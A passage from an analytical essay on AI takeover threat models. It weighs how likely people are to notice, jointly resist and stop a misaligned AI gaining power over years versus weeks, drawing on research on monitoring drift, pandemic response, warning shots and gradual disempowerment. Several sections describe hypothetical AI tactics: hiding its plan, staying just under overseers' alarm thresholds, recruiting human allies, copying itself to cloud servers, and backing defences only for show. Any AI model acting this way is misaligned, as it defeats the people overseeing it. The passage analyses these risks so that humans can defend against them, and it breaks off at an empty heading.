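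The underlying disagreement between the critic and the first participant was about whether the losses compound. If people lose 3% of their remaining control every year, they have about half of it left after 23 years and 22% after 50. If they lose 10% once and then learn to build AIs that take no more, they keep 90%. The critic thought the one-off loss was more likely because alignment would improve. The first participant thought perfect alignment was unattainable, so some drift would always continue.

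Neither of them expected people to be fooled. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to raise r by publishing more information, since people who see that they are losing control and think the benefits are worth it already know what the information would tell them. But the two were discussing AIs whose influence was visible. A misaligned AI planning a takeover would hide that the loss of control would be total, and people who would accept a small, known loss might well refuse a total one. Information about the AI's intentions could still change their minds, even if information about its size and wealth didn't.

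### What experiments say about slow change

Some psychologists have tested whether people overlook a change because it comes gradually. The experiment closest to the present question, reported in Gino and Bazerman's *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), should not be relied on. In it, 76 people approved or rejected estimates of how much money was in a jar, which always held about $10. For half of them, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round to the same level. Both groups then judged six identical inflated estimates. The paper reports that people approved 52% of them after the gradual rise and 24% after the jump. Participants had a slight incentive to be lenient, since approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents and carried a one in ten chance of a $5 fine.

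In February 2025 Bazerman withdrew his support for the paper. He wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report the sources of the data in their joint papers, that a direct replication he took part in had not confirmed the results of a representative study. He also wrote that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had the raw data. The 52% and 24% therefore deserve no weight, however often people cite them as evidence that watchdogs miss gradual change. The failed replication doesn't show that watchdogs are good at noticing gradual change, either.

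Studies disagree about whether people are more likely to misbehave when change is gradual. In four experiments, *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* found severe corruption more likely when people got the chance all at once than when they had first engaged in minor corruption. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes a study in which people cheated at double the rate when the opportunities grew gradually. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) reports six experiments in which gradual change was one of several things that helped turn repeated cheating into continuous cheating. These findings matter more for an AI company's staff, who might loosen their own safety rules a little at a time, than for people watching an AI from outside.

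*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) offers better evidence about watchers, and at first sight it contradicts the explaining-away argument. The researchers showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The same effect appeared when 48 people judged whether faces were threatening, and when 84 people acted as an ethics board for research proposals. When unethical proposals became rare, the board members rejected more of the ambiguous ones. With the dots, the effect persisted even when people were warned about the change, or were instructed and paid to stay consistent.

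If an AI behaves better and better while it waits, its overseers may become alarmed by small oddities they would once have ignored, rather than growing complacent. That favours the exposure argument, because they would be more likely to flag a real sign. But they would also flag more harmless events, so everyone else would take each flag less seriously.

The effect also works in reverse. In another experiment, with 22 students, Levari and colleagues raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, and the students became less willing to call a borderline dot blue. AI incidents of all kinds could become more common during a slow takeover, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario. People's standard for an alarming incident would then rise, and they might overlook in year five an incident that would have shocked them in year one. The experiments therefore support the version of the explaining-away argument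 in which people get used to trouble, and count against the version in which they get used to calm.

### From coloured dots to people who monitor AI

People whose job is to look for rare things often show the opposite of Levari's main result. In a simulated airport baggage check, searchers missed many more guns and knives when weapons appeared in 2% of the bags than when they appeared in half. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) describe that study in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* and set out to explain the conflict. They had people judge dots both with and without feedback on each answer, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, the 51 people in the results called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in Levari's experiments, but with feedback they called fewer dots blue.

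Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they say "no" and start saying "yes" more, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious about saying "yes". A second experiment used rounded and bumpy shapes instead of colours, and feedback again made people more cautious. Without feedback, people became more willing to say "yes", but not if they had already done the version with feedback, apparently because they had stayed cautious.

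Staff who monitor AI systems get lopsided feedback, because they learn about false alarms but not about missed signs. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 logged actions, and 10 of them serve a hidden plan. An automatic monitor catches 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions. The staff receive about 109 flags, 100 of which are false alarms. A thorough investigation will identify all the false alarms, but the staff never learn about the action the monitor missed. Neither experiment tested feedback like this. It seems likely to make people more cautious about raising the alarm, perhaps more so than full feedback would, since every error they hear about is a false alarm. If the investigation is hasty, some of the 9 real signs will also be marked harmless, which teaches the staff to ignore signs like them.

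It is uncertain how much of this carries over to experts. The participants were students and online workers who saw each dot or shape for half a second, with little at stake, and the change they missed took place over minutes or hours. An AI company's investigators can spend a week on one case, consult each other, and check logs from two years ago, which are large advantages, especially against a moving baseline. But expertise alone doesn't solve the problem, since studies of visual search find that experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. And unlike the dots, a misaligned AI could learn where its overseers draw the line and keep its actions just on the harmless side.

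An automatic monitor with a fixed threshold doesn't drift the way people do, but the people who set the threshold still can, and a month of false alarms gives them good reason to raise it. Planting known examples of suspicious behaviour in the logs can help, because staff then also find out what they miss. None of these experiments gives a number for r, but they suggest checking, in any scenario, whether alarming events are becoming rarer or more common and what kind of mistakes the watchers hear about.

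### Questions to ask about a sign

The table applies such questions to one sign from each invented case. The emptied accounts are much harder to mistake for progress, but people could still blame them on human criminals, so r can be low on the fast path as well. The answers are judgements about these two cases and could differ in another scenario.

| Question | Five-year case: an AI-managed firm buys a data centre | Three-week case: an AI empties corporate accounts |
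|---|---|---|
| How much likelier is this from a misaligned AI than from a harmless one? | Hardly at all | Much likelier, but human thieves do it too |
| Who benefits from the step right away? | The seller, the firm's owners, its customers | Only the AI and its helpers |
| What do people compare it with? | Last year's purchases | A normal day, with no money missing |
| Did anyone say beforehand what would count as alarming? | Only if a regulator has set a limit | Yes, the law forbids theft |
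| If people fix the immediate problem, do they also look for its cause? | Nobody sees a problem to fix | The bank may refund the money and stop there |
| Are similar events becoming more common? | Yes, across the whole industry | Perhaps, if AI-assisted fraud is rising |
| Do the watchers learn about the signs they missed, or only about false alarms? | Mostly about false alarms | About some misses, when victims complain |
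| Does the evidence come from records that the AI can't alter? | The building, yes; the reason for buying it, no | The bank's records, if the AI hasn't reached them |
| Does anyone hold this sign and the earlier ones together? | Probably not | Possibly, if the police link the thefts |

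## Judging whether recognised danger would bring a joint response

Suppose the people who see a sign recognise that a misaligned AI is gaining power. They need others to act with them, and c is the chance that enough people and institutions join in. How many are enough depends on whether they want to stop one AI or prevent others like it.

### Stopping one AI and removing the cause

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* uses "correction" to mean noticing that an AI is seeking power in unintended ways and preventing it from getting that power. Some corrections are easy. A laboratory that notices its AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut the AI down without asking anyone.

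But the training method that gave the AI its goals is still in use at that laboratory, and perhaps at its competitors. The laboratory could penalise the next model for opening wallets, but Carlsmith would call that a band-aid, because it changes the behaviour without changing the goals. He thinks people would probably have to change at least one of three conditions to keep the problem from returning: alignment is hard, risky AI is profitable to use, and many separate actors can decide to take the risk. Research might solve the first. Changing the other two requires agreement among competitors, and a developer that pays for a safer method while its rivals don't will fall behind them.

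The difference matters a great deal for c. Suppose five bodies, such as the developer's board, its cloud provider and a regulator, could each shut down one particular AI, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9%. Now suppose five developers could each build the same dangerous kind of AI, and each has an 80% chance of agreeing not to. The chance that all five agree is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. (Real developers watch each other, so their decisions wouldn't be independent. One refusal could easily cause four more.)

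In a fast takeover, people may only need to shut down one AI to survive the month. A slow takeover leaves time for successors with the same goals, so people may have to stop dangerous AIs repeatedly. If they have a 90% chance of stopping each year's dangerous AI, they have only a 59% chance of stopping five in a row.

Carlsmith expects serious incidents to set off wider changes, such as product recalls, new laws and international agreements. A frightening enough failure might lead to global bans that would otherwise seem out of the question. He Offers climate change as a counterexample. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. More than 30 years later, the problem was still getting worse. He notes that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier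 to trace to its source, which is true of the invented three-week case but much less true of the five-year one.

### What governments did with the warnings of COVID-19

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna argues that most of the world's institutions wasted their chances during COVID-19 to learn from experience, act on warning signs and reach a timely consensus. People expect a slow takeoff to be safer because it offers these same three advantages.

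The lessons countries had learned from earlier epidemics such as SARS didn't carry over well to COVID-19, which also spread through people without symptoms. *Why we fail to prepare for disasters* (Harford, 2020) lists SARS, two kinds of influenza, Ebola and MERS, each of which caused brief alarm and then neglect. Work on coronavirus vaccines picked up after SARS in 2003, but interest waned after 2004. Krakovna later added that even during the pandemic, Britain delayed locking down against the Alpha variant for political reasons, including a wish not to "cancel Christmas", although officials knew by then that early lockdowns worked much better.

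Western countries had at least a month's warning while COVID-19 spread in China, but most of them didn't use it to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. These were cheap precautions against a danger that experts had described for years and that nearly everyone could understand. Krakovna expects governments to do worse with a danger as abstract as AI takeover.

Consensus also came late, with people still calling the virus overblown or just like the flu in March 2020. Anyone who acted in time had to do so before most people agreed, and risked looking hysterical when dismissing the danger seemed prudent. Krakovna concludes that unless institutions improve, a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one.

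One reader objected that the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff. The virus appeared suddenly, and it took months of data to show that it was worse than seasonal flu. In a slow takeoff, the reader argued, AI would have been doing much of the world's work for years, and its effects would be as plain as those of cars. Krakovna replied that the response during 2020 resembles a takeoff lasting months, but that the level of readiness before 2020 is the better guide to a slow one. She also doubted that seeing AI everywhere would alarm people, because some owners of a household robot would see it behave well and decide that the fears were exaggerated. She wasn't very confident in the comparison overall.

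Another reader pointed out that most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. This was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for a danger that grows over years. The reader conceded that a slow danger might never produce the sense of crisis that makes governments decide so quickly.

That concession seems to me the most useful point in the exchange for judging a scenario.

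Governments did little in the 17 years between SARS and COVID-19 and then changed daily life in two months. Extra years of warning therefore matter less than they seem to, and a sudden, visible harm matters more. The three-week case includes such a harm when the corporate accounts are emptied, but the five-year case has none until people try to shut the AI down.

There is some evidence that institutions improve with practice. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* criticises earlier comparisons with COVID-19 for dating from the middle of the crisis, and Krakovna's later additions are slightly more hopeful. She writes that governments generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, so smaller AI disasters might also teach them to respond, at least to warnings like those they have already seen.

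### Technologies that people restricted or gave up

Responding to a pandemic requires governments to do many things well at once, whereas stopping an AI may only require people to refrain from something. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that people show this kind of restraint more often than one might think. The US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Safety or ethical concerns have also slowed nuclear power, fracking and genetically modified food. Hardly any country pursues human cloning, and this required no negotiation between countries. In the 1970s, biologists paused some of their experiments on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) and then agreed on rules at a conference at Asilomar in California.

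The Effective Altruism Forum post questioning whether slow takeoff is safer gives less encouraging examples. People turned against the pesticide DDT after it nearly wiped out several bird species, including the bald eagle. Armies gave up chemical weapons, which do little against a prepared opponent. Airships were already losing to aeroplanes when the Hindenburg burned. South Africa, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up their nuclear weapons, but no major nuclear power has cut its arsenal enough to weaken its deterrent.

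In a later online discussion, one participant recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's summary of such cases: "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". This fits chemical weapons and human cloning. It also fits CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, because manufacturers had equally good substitutes.

Nuclear non-proliferation fits less well, since many governments had good reason to want the bomb. It helped that the United States and the Soviet Union both stood to lose if it spread, and that many smaller states depended on one or the other for protection. England had no such leverage when it tried to keep the machines of the Industrial Revolution to itself, and everyone outside England gained by defying it. It forbade skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export machinery, but as *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) recounts, the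 technology spread anyway.

AI in general looks more like the steam engine than like CFCs, but an AI known to be planning a takeover is different because it endangers its owner too. Grace argues that no deep economic force pushes people to build a machine that would destroy them, just as none pushes them to build other useless machines. But the owners may not be sure that the AI is planning a takeover. In *AI 2027*, the committee that kept Agent-4 running had only inconclusive evidence. If the evidence had been conclusive, the members would have had little to gain from voting the same way. Proof that convinces the AI's owners may therefore matter more for c than much greater public concern.

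A joint response also needs terms that rival states find acceptable. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what researchers have drawn from such cases, reports the argument that a proposal can't look fair to rivals if it locks in one nation's lead. The review also finds that new technologies can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, though most still fail.

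### The argument over warning shots

*Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (Nate Soares, 2022) argues against relying on a warning shot to provide the missing proof, as many people hope it would. Its test case is gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous or more contagious in order to study them. Soares thought that a global ban should have been easy after a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, especially since governments often fund the research themselves and few people have a stake in it. Yet campaigners had achieved almost nothing. He expected governments to do worse with AI, because far more money is at stake and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

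In May 2025, a US executive order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. But the order came more than five years after the COVID-19 pandemic began, and it covered only one country's funding.

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, replied that COVID-19 is only one example and that a government can be competent at one thing while failing at something easier. He put the remaining hope at perhaps 10%, and wanted someone to look for cases where governments had responded well, focusing on those most like AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists what makes warning shots lead to effective change as a question for future research. Another commenter observed that governments already do some of what AI policy needs, such as imposing sanctions on rivals, and that they treat AI as a national security matter.

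The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave the reply that seems hardest to answer. He questioned the assumption that a warning shot has to work through governments. A warning shot could also convince researchers that the risk is real and help people inside AI companies get particular safeguards adopted. Soares's evidence about governments has little bearing on these effects.

Competition limits how far a joint response could go. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to deploy advanced AI and finds that a warning shot by itself doesn't slow the race down. For example, suppose the first developer to deploy gains 10, the second gains nothing, and either way there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which each loses D. Coming first is worth 10 − 0.1D and coming second is worth −0.1D. The difference is 10 whatever the value of D, so a developer that learns the disaster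 would be worse has no new reason to let its rival win. If each developer instead believes that its own AI carries a 10% risk and its rival's carries 12%, coming first is better by 10 + 0.02D, so a worse disaster gives each more reason to hurry.

This leaves out the possibility that neither deploys, which is worth 0 to both. With an even chance of winning, racing is worth 5 − 0.1D to each developer. If they think D is 20, racing is worth 3 and both prefer to race. If a warning shot persuades them that D is 100, racing is worth −5 and both would rather agree not to deploy. But neither has a reason to stop alone. The paper similarly concludes that a warning shot works only if it is severe enough to prompt outside measures, such as making developers liable for the harm or having the winner share its gains. Shah's route is therefore most promising for safeguards that a company can adopt without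 losing the race.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an online essay from 2026, sets out eight conditions for a warning shot to succeed. The event must be likely, early enough, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and someone must have a workable policy ready. The essay compares two cyberattacks that didn't involve AI agents. In 2015, attackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The attack did no physical damage, but the resulting queues for petrol led the White House to get involved.

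Most signs of a slow takeover would not be sudden enough to meet the essay's condition. Even a sudden event might not turn people against AI, since the obvious answer to an AI-assisted cyberattack is to buy more AI for defence. The essay concludes that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response, and that governments should act without waiting for one. Its standard for an adequate response is high, because it calls for a halt to the development of more capable general AI. An event far too weak to bring about that halt could still get one dangerous system switched off.

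### What an emergency response would require

The last of those eight conditions is the one people can meet in advance. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes its author's alarm at first seeing a computer talk, and attributes that alarm mostly to years of earlier thinking about what such an event would mean. The author thinks some previous warning shots failed because even the experts couldn't agree on what was happening.

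In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examine whether the US federal government could handle an AI emergency. In their main scenario, an AI speeds up its developer's research tenfold and the company gradually loses control of it. They divide the government's task into detection, escalation and response, and find gaps in all three.

Some employees in the scenario are worried but don't know whom to contact. The rules in force in 2024 required developers to report formal safety test results, but not dangerous abilities that staff noticed in other ways. A junior official who received a report might not know where to send it, and a senior official might not see why faster AI research was a security matter. To close these gaps, Wasil and colleagues recommend regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline staffed by trained people, and inspectors stationed inside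 the companies, as in nuclear power plants. They also want written plans with clear triggers, and drills to test them.

They say that within 48 hours of detecting the danger, the government should halt the AI's development, secure its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and bring together experts on AI and national security. One government could do this alone. The later steps could take weeks to years and depend on China. If the United States and China can verify an agreement, they might limit dangerous development together. Otherwise, the United States might take over development while restricting China's access to computing power, and the race would continue.

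The AI in this scenario also helps its allies in the company argue that they should have power and that the people calling for more safety shouldn't be trusted. A commenter on Krakovna's post also expected dangerous AIs to find human allies who would block a response, and expected AI risk to become a partisan issue. Viruses and refrigerants can't recruit human allies, so the historical record may make a joint response to AI look easier than it would be.

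Governments have made some preparations since 2024. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California now requires developers to report loss-of-control incidents, and that the European Union's code of practice treats loss of control as a systemic risk. But *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a finding by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that governments were underprepared for a major AI incident in the next one to three years. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points out that Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. It suggests imagining that an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers today. Officials should be able to say who would detect the copying, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers that agency would need.

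This exercise is close to the first step of the three-week case, and a government that had practised it would have a much better chance there. It would help less in the five-year case, where the AI doesn't break into any systems and might never trigger an emergency response. The slow path gives governments more time to organise a joint response, but emergency planning mostly helps them do so on the fast path.

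### A checklist for the joint response

1. Who must agree? List the people who could stop this AI, and separately those who would have to agree before nobody built another like it. If one body can act alone, c may be high even when most people are undecided. If every developer or rival state has to agree, the most reluctant one decides the outcome.

2. Who loses by stopping? In the three-week case, almost nobody except the AI's paid helpers. In the five-year case, the losers include the firms' owners, their customers and the ministries that rely on the AI's advice. Check whether they could switch to a substitute, as the makers of CFCs did, and whether the AI can help them argue against stopping.

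3. How long did past decisions of this kind take? Governments took about two months to respond to COVID-19 in early 2020. Biologists called for a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments in July 1974 and met at Asilomar seven months later to agree on rules. Chemists warned about CFCs in 1974, and states signed the Montreal Protocol to limit them in 1987. The climate problem has been on governments' agendas for more than half a century.

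4. Does the scenario allow that long? Count from the day people recognise the danger, rather than from the AI's first step, and stop at the point of no return. If people in the five-year case recognise the plan halfway through the second year and the point of no return comes at the end of the third, they have 18 months. That is long enough for a response like the ones in 2020 or at Asilomar, but far too short for another Montreal Protocol. In the three-week case they may have a few days, in which they could carry out an existing plan but hardly negotiate a new one.

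## Checking how long a response would still work

The earlier part of those 18 months would be more useful than the later part. If a response begun early fails, people can try again, but one begun in the last month has to work at the first attempt, against an AI that by then has more copies, more money and more people relying on it. A response also has to finish before the point of no return, so if shutting the AI down takes six months of court orders and replacement contracts, people have to start at least six months before that point. The chance that a response works, e, therefore depends on when it begins, and anyone judging a scenario needs to estimate e for several start dates.

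### Losing control while life looks normal

In his short 2020 essay *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that the date to worry about is the day people can no longer significantly reduce the risk. That day may come years before any AI visibly rules anyone. In one of his examples, a laboratory still has its superhuman AI locked up, but nobody knows how to align it. Competitors will soon release their own versions, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The conquest might then take years, but people could oppose the released AIs only with another misaligned AI. In another example, fairly weak AIs spread through the economy and are so profitable that nobody can win political support for slowing development. He also imagines AI that is good at little except persuasion but has made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

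Kokotajlo's point of no return is broader than the one used here. In these examples, people could often still switch the machines off if enough people agreed to, so they have lost c before e. The two losses have different remedies. A frightening incident might bring people to agree, but agreement won't help once the AI has spread to machines that nobody can reach.

Economic figures might give no warning of either loss. A related essay on why world GDP is a poor gauge of AI progress points out that growth and loss of control both follow from advances in AI, but after different delays. To speed up a whole economy, firms have to design new products, test them, build factories and displace established competitors. They also need AI that costs less than the workers it replaces. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive for that, but it could still be the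 power behind a political faction. It might not even need to govern, and could start by persuading officials that existing safety methods work, which many respected people would already be saying.

The essay's historical precedent is the European empires. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. The essay warns against relying heavily on this comparison, and one obvious problem with it is that people in conquered Mexico knew what had happened without GDP figures. The precedent shows that one popular indicator can fail to reflect a huge transfer of power, but not that people would fail to notice it.

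A slow takeoff can also end with one AI holding a decisive advantage, a lead so large that nobody can stop it. According to the same essay, a conqueror can start with a modest advantage and build on it, as Cortés did in Mexico in two years. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the ratios of power between AIs stay the same if they all grow exponentially, but if the growth rate itself rises, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead.

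Suppose one developer is always six months ahead of its rival. When AI capabilities double every year, its AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. Once they double every three months, the same lead makes it 4 times as capable, and if they double every month, 64 times. The gap in capability might therefore become decisive even if the takeoff lasted for years and the rival never fell more than six months behind.

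### How people could lose their leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* has the most detailed account of how people could gradually lose their means of responding. Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human labour and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has been true of every society so far.

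Businesses make what ordinary people want because those people have money to spend, and most of them have it because somebody needs their work. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI does the work more cheaply, workers receive less of the income, and businesses have less reason to serve them. Companies that require human approval for every decision also lose business to companies that don't.

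States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives citizens some influence even under a dictator, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil revenue, which depends less on its citizens. Similarly, an ideology that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear along with their communities, but if AIs can create and spread ideas among themselves, the ideology can survive without those people.

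These losses reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. Voters might respond by having the government tax those companies and pay everyone an income. That would feed people, but they would then rely on a government that no longer needed them. Asking the state to protect culture has a similar drawback, because it gives officials more control over what citizens know.

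The results could look excellent for a long time, with high growth, less crime and efficient public services, while people had less and less say in what happened. At the extreme, AI-run industries would outbid people for land and energy until many couldn't afford necessities.

How long a response would still work depends on what tools people have left, and each stage of a takeover takes one away. For example, dockers can strike against an AI-managed port only while it needs dockers, and a boycott hurts a firm only if it sells to people.

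No AI in this account has to scheme, so there is no plot to discover and the exposure argument does not apply. A misaligned AI would make matters worse in at least two ways. It could steer the dependence on AI that people were creating anyway, for instance by advising a ministry to automate network security before payroll. It would also resist when people tried to take control back. Without such an AI, reversing course might be ruinously expensive but still possible. Kulveit and colleagues, however, argue that the loss of control could be effectively irreversible even then.

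### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The paper considers whether people would simply notice and coordinate. It argues that a country that gives up the benefits of AI falls behind those that don't, and that companies will try harder to get around a restriction the more it costs them. These points show that coordination would be difficult, but not that it would fail, and Jedlička's complaint that such scenarios leave out the opposition has some force here.

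Kulveit and colleagues also consider whether the economy, culture and the state would keep each other in check. They reply that harmful influence can spread between these systems as easily as helpful influence, and give the example of tobacco companies, which spent decades using their money to shape policy and public attitudes. But governments did eventually tax cigarettes heavily and restrict their advertising, and smoking fell, so the example also supports the view that these systems can correct each other. A defender of the paper could answer that the voters, doctors and officials who won that fight were people the state still needed. The question is then whether people would keep their leverage for as long as a correction takes, which for tobacco was decades.

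The comparison with oil states is open to question too. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, but it already had strong institutions and still needed its citizens' labour and taxes. No country has yet tested the extreme case, in which a state needs neither, so the paper's conclusion deserves less confidence than its description of the incentives.

People might also keep their power by owning the AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that ownership doesn't protect anyone for long when technology changes fast, since the English landed aristocracy was rich when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocracy lost power to other people, and a law that forbids AIs to own property might last longer than a custom that favoured landowners. If the owners rely on AI to manage what they own, such a law may not help them much.

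### What defenders could build with the same years

People can also use a slow takeover to strengthen their defences. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the scenario lets the leading AI gain almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. Yet even in the scenario's bad ending, cancer and ageing should be cured by 2029. Buterin argues that a world capable of those cures could also protect itself against much of what the AI uses to kill people.

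His main example is the attack that ends the story, which uses biological weapons that spread quietly. Better ventilation and ultraviolet light might cut the transmission of airborne diseases to a quarter. Instant tests could cut it to a third of that, because infected people would isolate themselves at once, and a modest boost to the immune system could reduce it by another third. Together, these measures would divide transmission by 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others where nobody is immune, and 15 divided by 18 is about 0.8, so even measles would die out. Sensors that sequence unfamiliar viruses in the air would also make a silent release much harder.

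Buterin is similarly hopeful about computer security. An AI that is very good at finding bugs gives attackers an advantage only until defenders have one too. If developers can run it on their own code before release, they find the bugs first. He also suggests that people resist manipulation by using AI analysts loyal to them. Equipping everyone would be slow, but equipping politicians, civil servants and a few programmers might be enough to protect the most important decisions.

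These defences don't have to be perfect. An AI that already holds a strong position might decide not to attack if the attack would probably fail in part. Buterin concludes that superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, and less dangerous still in thirty.

He is optimistic in this way only if the dominant AI does not control all the local forces responsible for physical security, cannot hack every country's defences at once, and does not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. In the five-year case, the AI manages security for more and more organisations and advises ministries on regulation, so these conditions would become less likely to hold over the years, just as the technology improved.

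Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that longer timelines leave more room for defences, but he asks who would build them. In his scenario, misaligned AIs do most of the research, and they could fund some defensive projects for show while leaving out the ones that would stop them. In the same discussion, Tom Davidson proposes asking the AI for its 50 most promising defences, separately asking human experts for theirs, and treating a great idea missing from the AI's list as some evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo expects the evidence to be too ambiguous. He argues that outsiders can't agree today on what a responsible AI company should be doing, so a company can do very little and still not look guilty.

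They also disagree about how far behind the defenders can be and still succeed. Kokotajlo thinks that aligned AIs would probably lose to a misaligned one with a six-month lead. Davidson replies that six months shouldn't matter much because building physical infrastructure takes years. The doubling times above suggest that a six-month lead could be overwhelming in a contest of hacking and persuasion, where the AI needs only existing machines. It would matter far less if the attacker needed factories, because even an AI 64 times as capable would have to wait for concrete to set.

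Several competing AIs might protect people better than one. But another participant, Lukas Finnveden, warns that if all the AIs are misaligned, they could unite against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson points out that any one of them could instead inform on the others, and that people can offer that AI a deal backed by courts. Finnveden doubts that people would offer enough.

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky raises a more practical objection by asking why, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. Defences often come after the first harm. For a slow takeover, this suggests that the chance of a successful response falls when the AI gains a new ability and recovers if people have time to catch up. Buterin's case for more time still holds, as long as the takeover doesn't become irreversible while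 that chance is reduced.

### Time to respond and time to die

Because killing everyone is difficult, humanity may seem to have extra time to respond. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans* (2025), Michael Vermeer describes his RAND team's study of whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. Even detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. An AI could make the planet uninhabitable with a few hundred megatons of powerful greenhouse gases, but it would have to produce them without international monitors stopping it.

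The team found that such an AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep operating without people. Vermeer doesn't estimate how long people would have to respond, but the need to hide suggests they would have some time, since producing hundreds of megatons of gas would require a large chemical industry.

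But that time helps only while people could still defeat the AI. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI that has already taken control doesn't need to hurry, because it could have billions of years to carry out its plans. Vermeer's obstacles, like Steckler's military bottlenecks, give people more time to respond only if the AI has to overcome them before it takes control.

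### Early action that has to continue

A model that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published in 2026 divides the AI labour that builds new AI into cooperative and uncooperative work, and has no single moment at which people lose control. Uncooperative work tends to make the next systems harder to oversee and correct. Cooperative work accidentally produces some uncooperative AI. People and cooperative AIs detect some of the misbehaviour and fix some of what they detect, while uncooperative AIs develop ways to evade them.

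In the model's central case, 5% of AI labour is uncooperative at the start. The share passes 10%, which EleutherAI treats as the threshold for high risk, about 1.4 years after AI starts contributing as much as people do to building AI. It eventually settles at about 25%. Starting with a lower share makes no lasting difference because it still rises to the same level, so an early response isn't enough if people relax afterwards. Permanently tripling monitoring effort keeps the share below 10%, as does fixing known problems about six times as fast.

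A delayed response could also need to be much larger. In *AI 2027*, misalignment rises abruptly when Agent-4 arrives. EleutherAI tries to reproduce that scenario by assuming that cooperative AIs fail 90% of the time when they try to build cooperative successors. Monitoring and fixing would then both have to become 30 times as productive even to hold the uncooperative share to slightly above 10%. Tripling the monitoring effort, which would have been enough in the central case, would be far too little.

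In the model, waiting for clearer evidence can also mean responding too late. The uncooperative share of AI labour stays low in 35% of simulated futures. That chance rises to 60% if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI and human contributions are equal, and falls to 29% if it is higher. The same check is more informative once AI contributes five times as much as people, when the figures are 79% and 22%. At the growth rate EleutherAI assumes, that is about a year later. But in a quarter of the futures that end with more than 20% of AI labour uncooperative, the share has already passed 20% by five months after equality, so the later check comes too late to prevent it.

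These figures are not a forecast, because the model keeps policy fixed and EleutherAI has only weak evidence for several important inputs. The model also treats all misbehaviour as the kind that spreads to later systems. If only a tenth of it spreads, the uncooperative share ends up at around 1.5% instead of 25%.

### Drawing the curve

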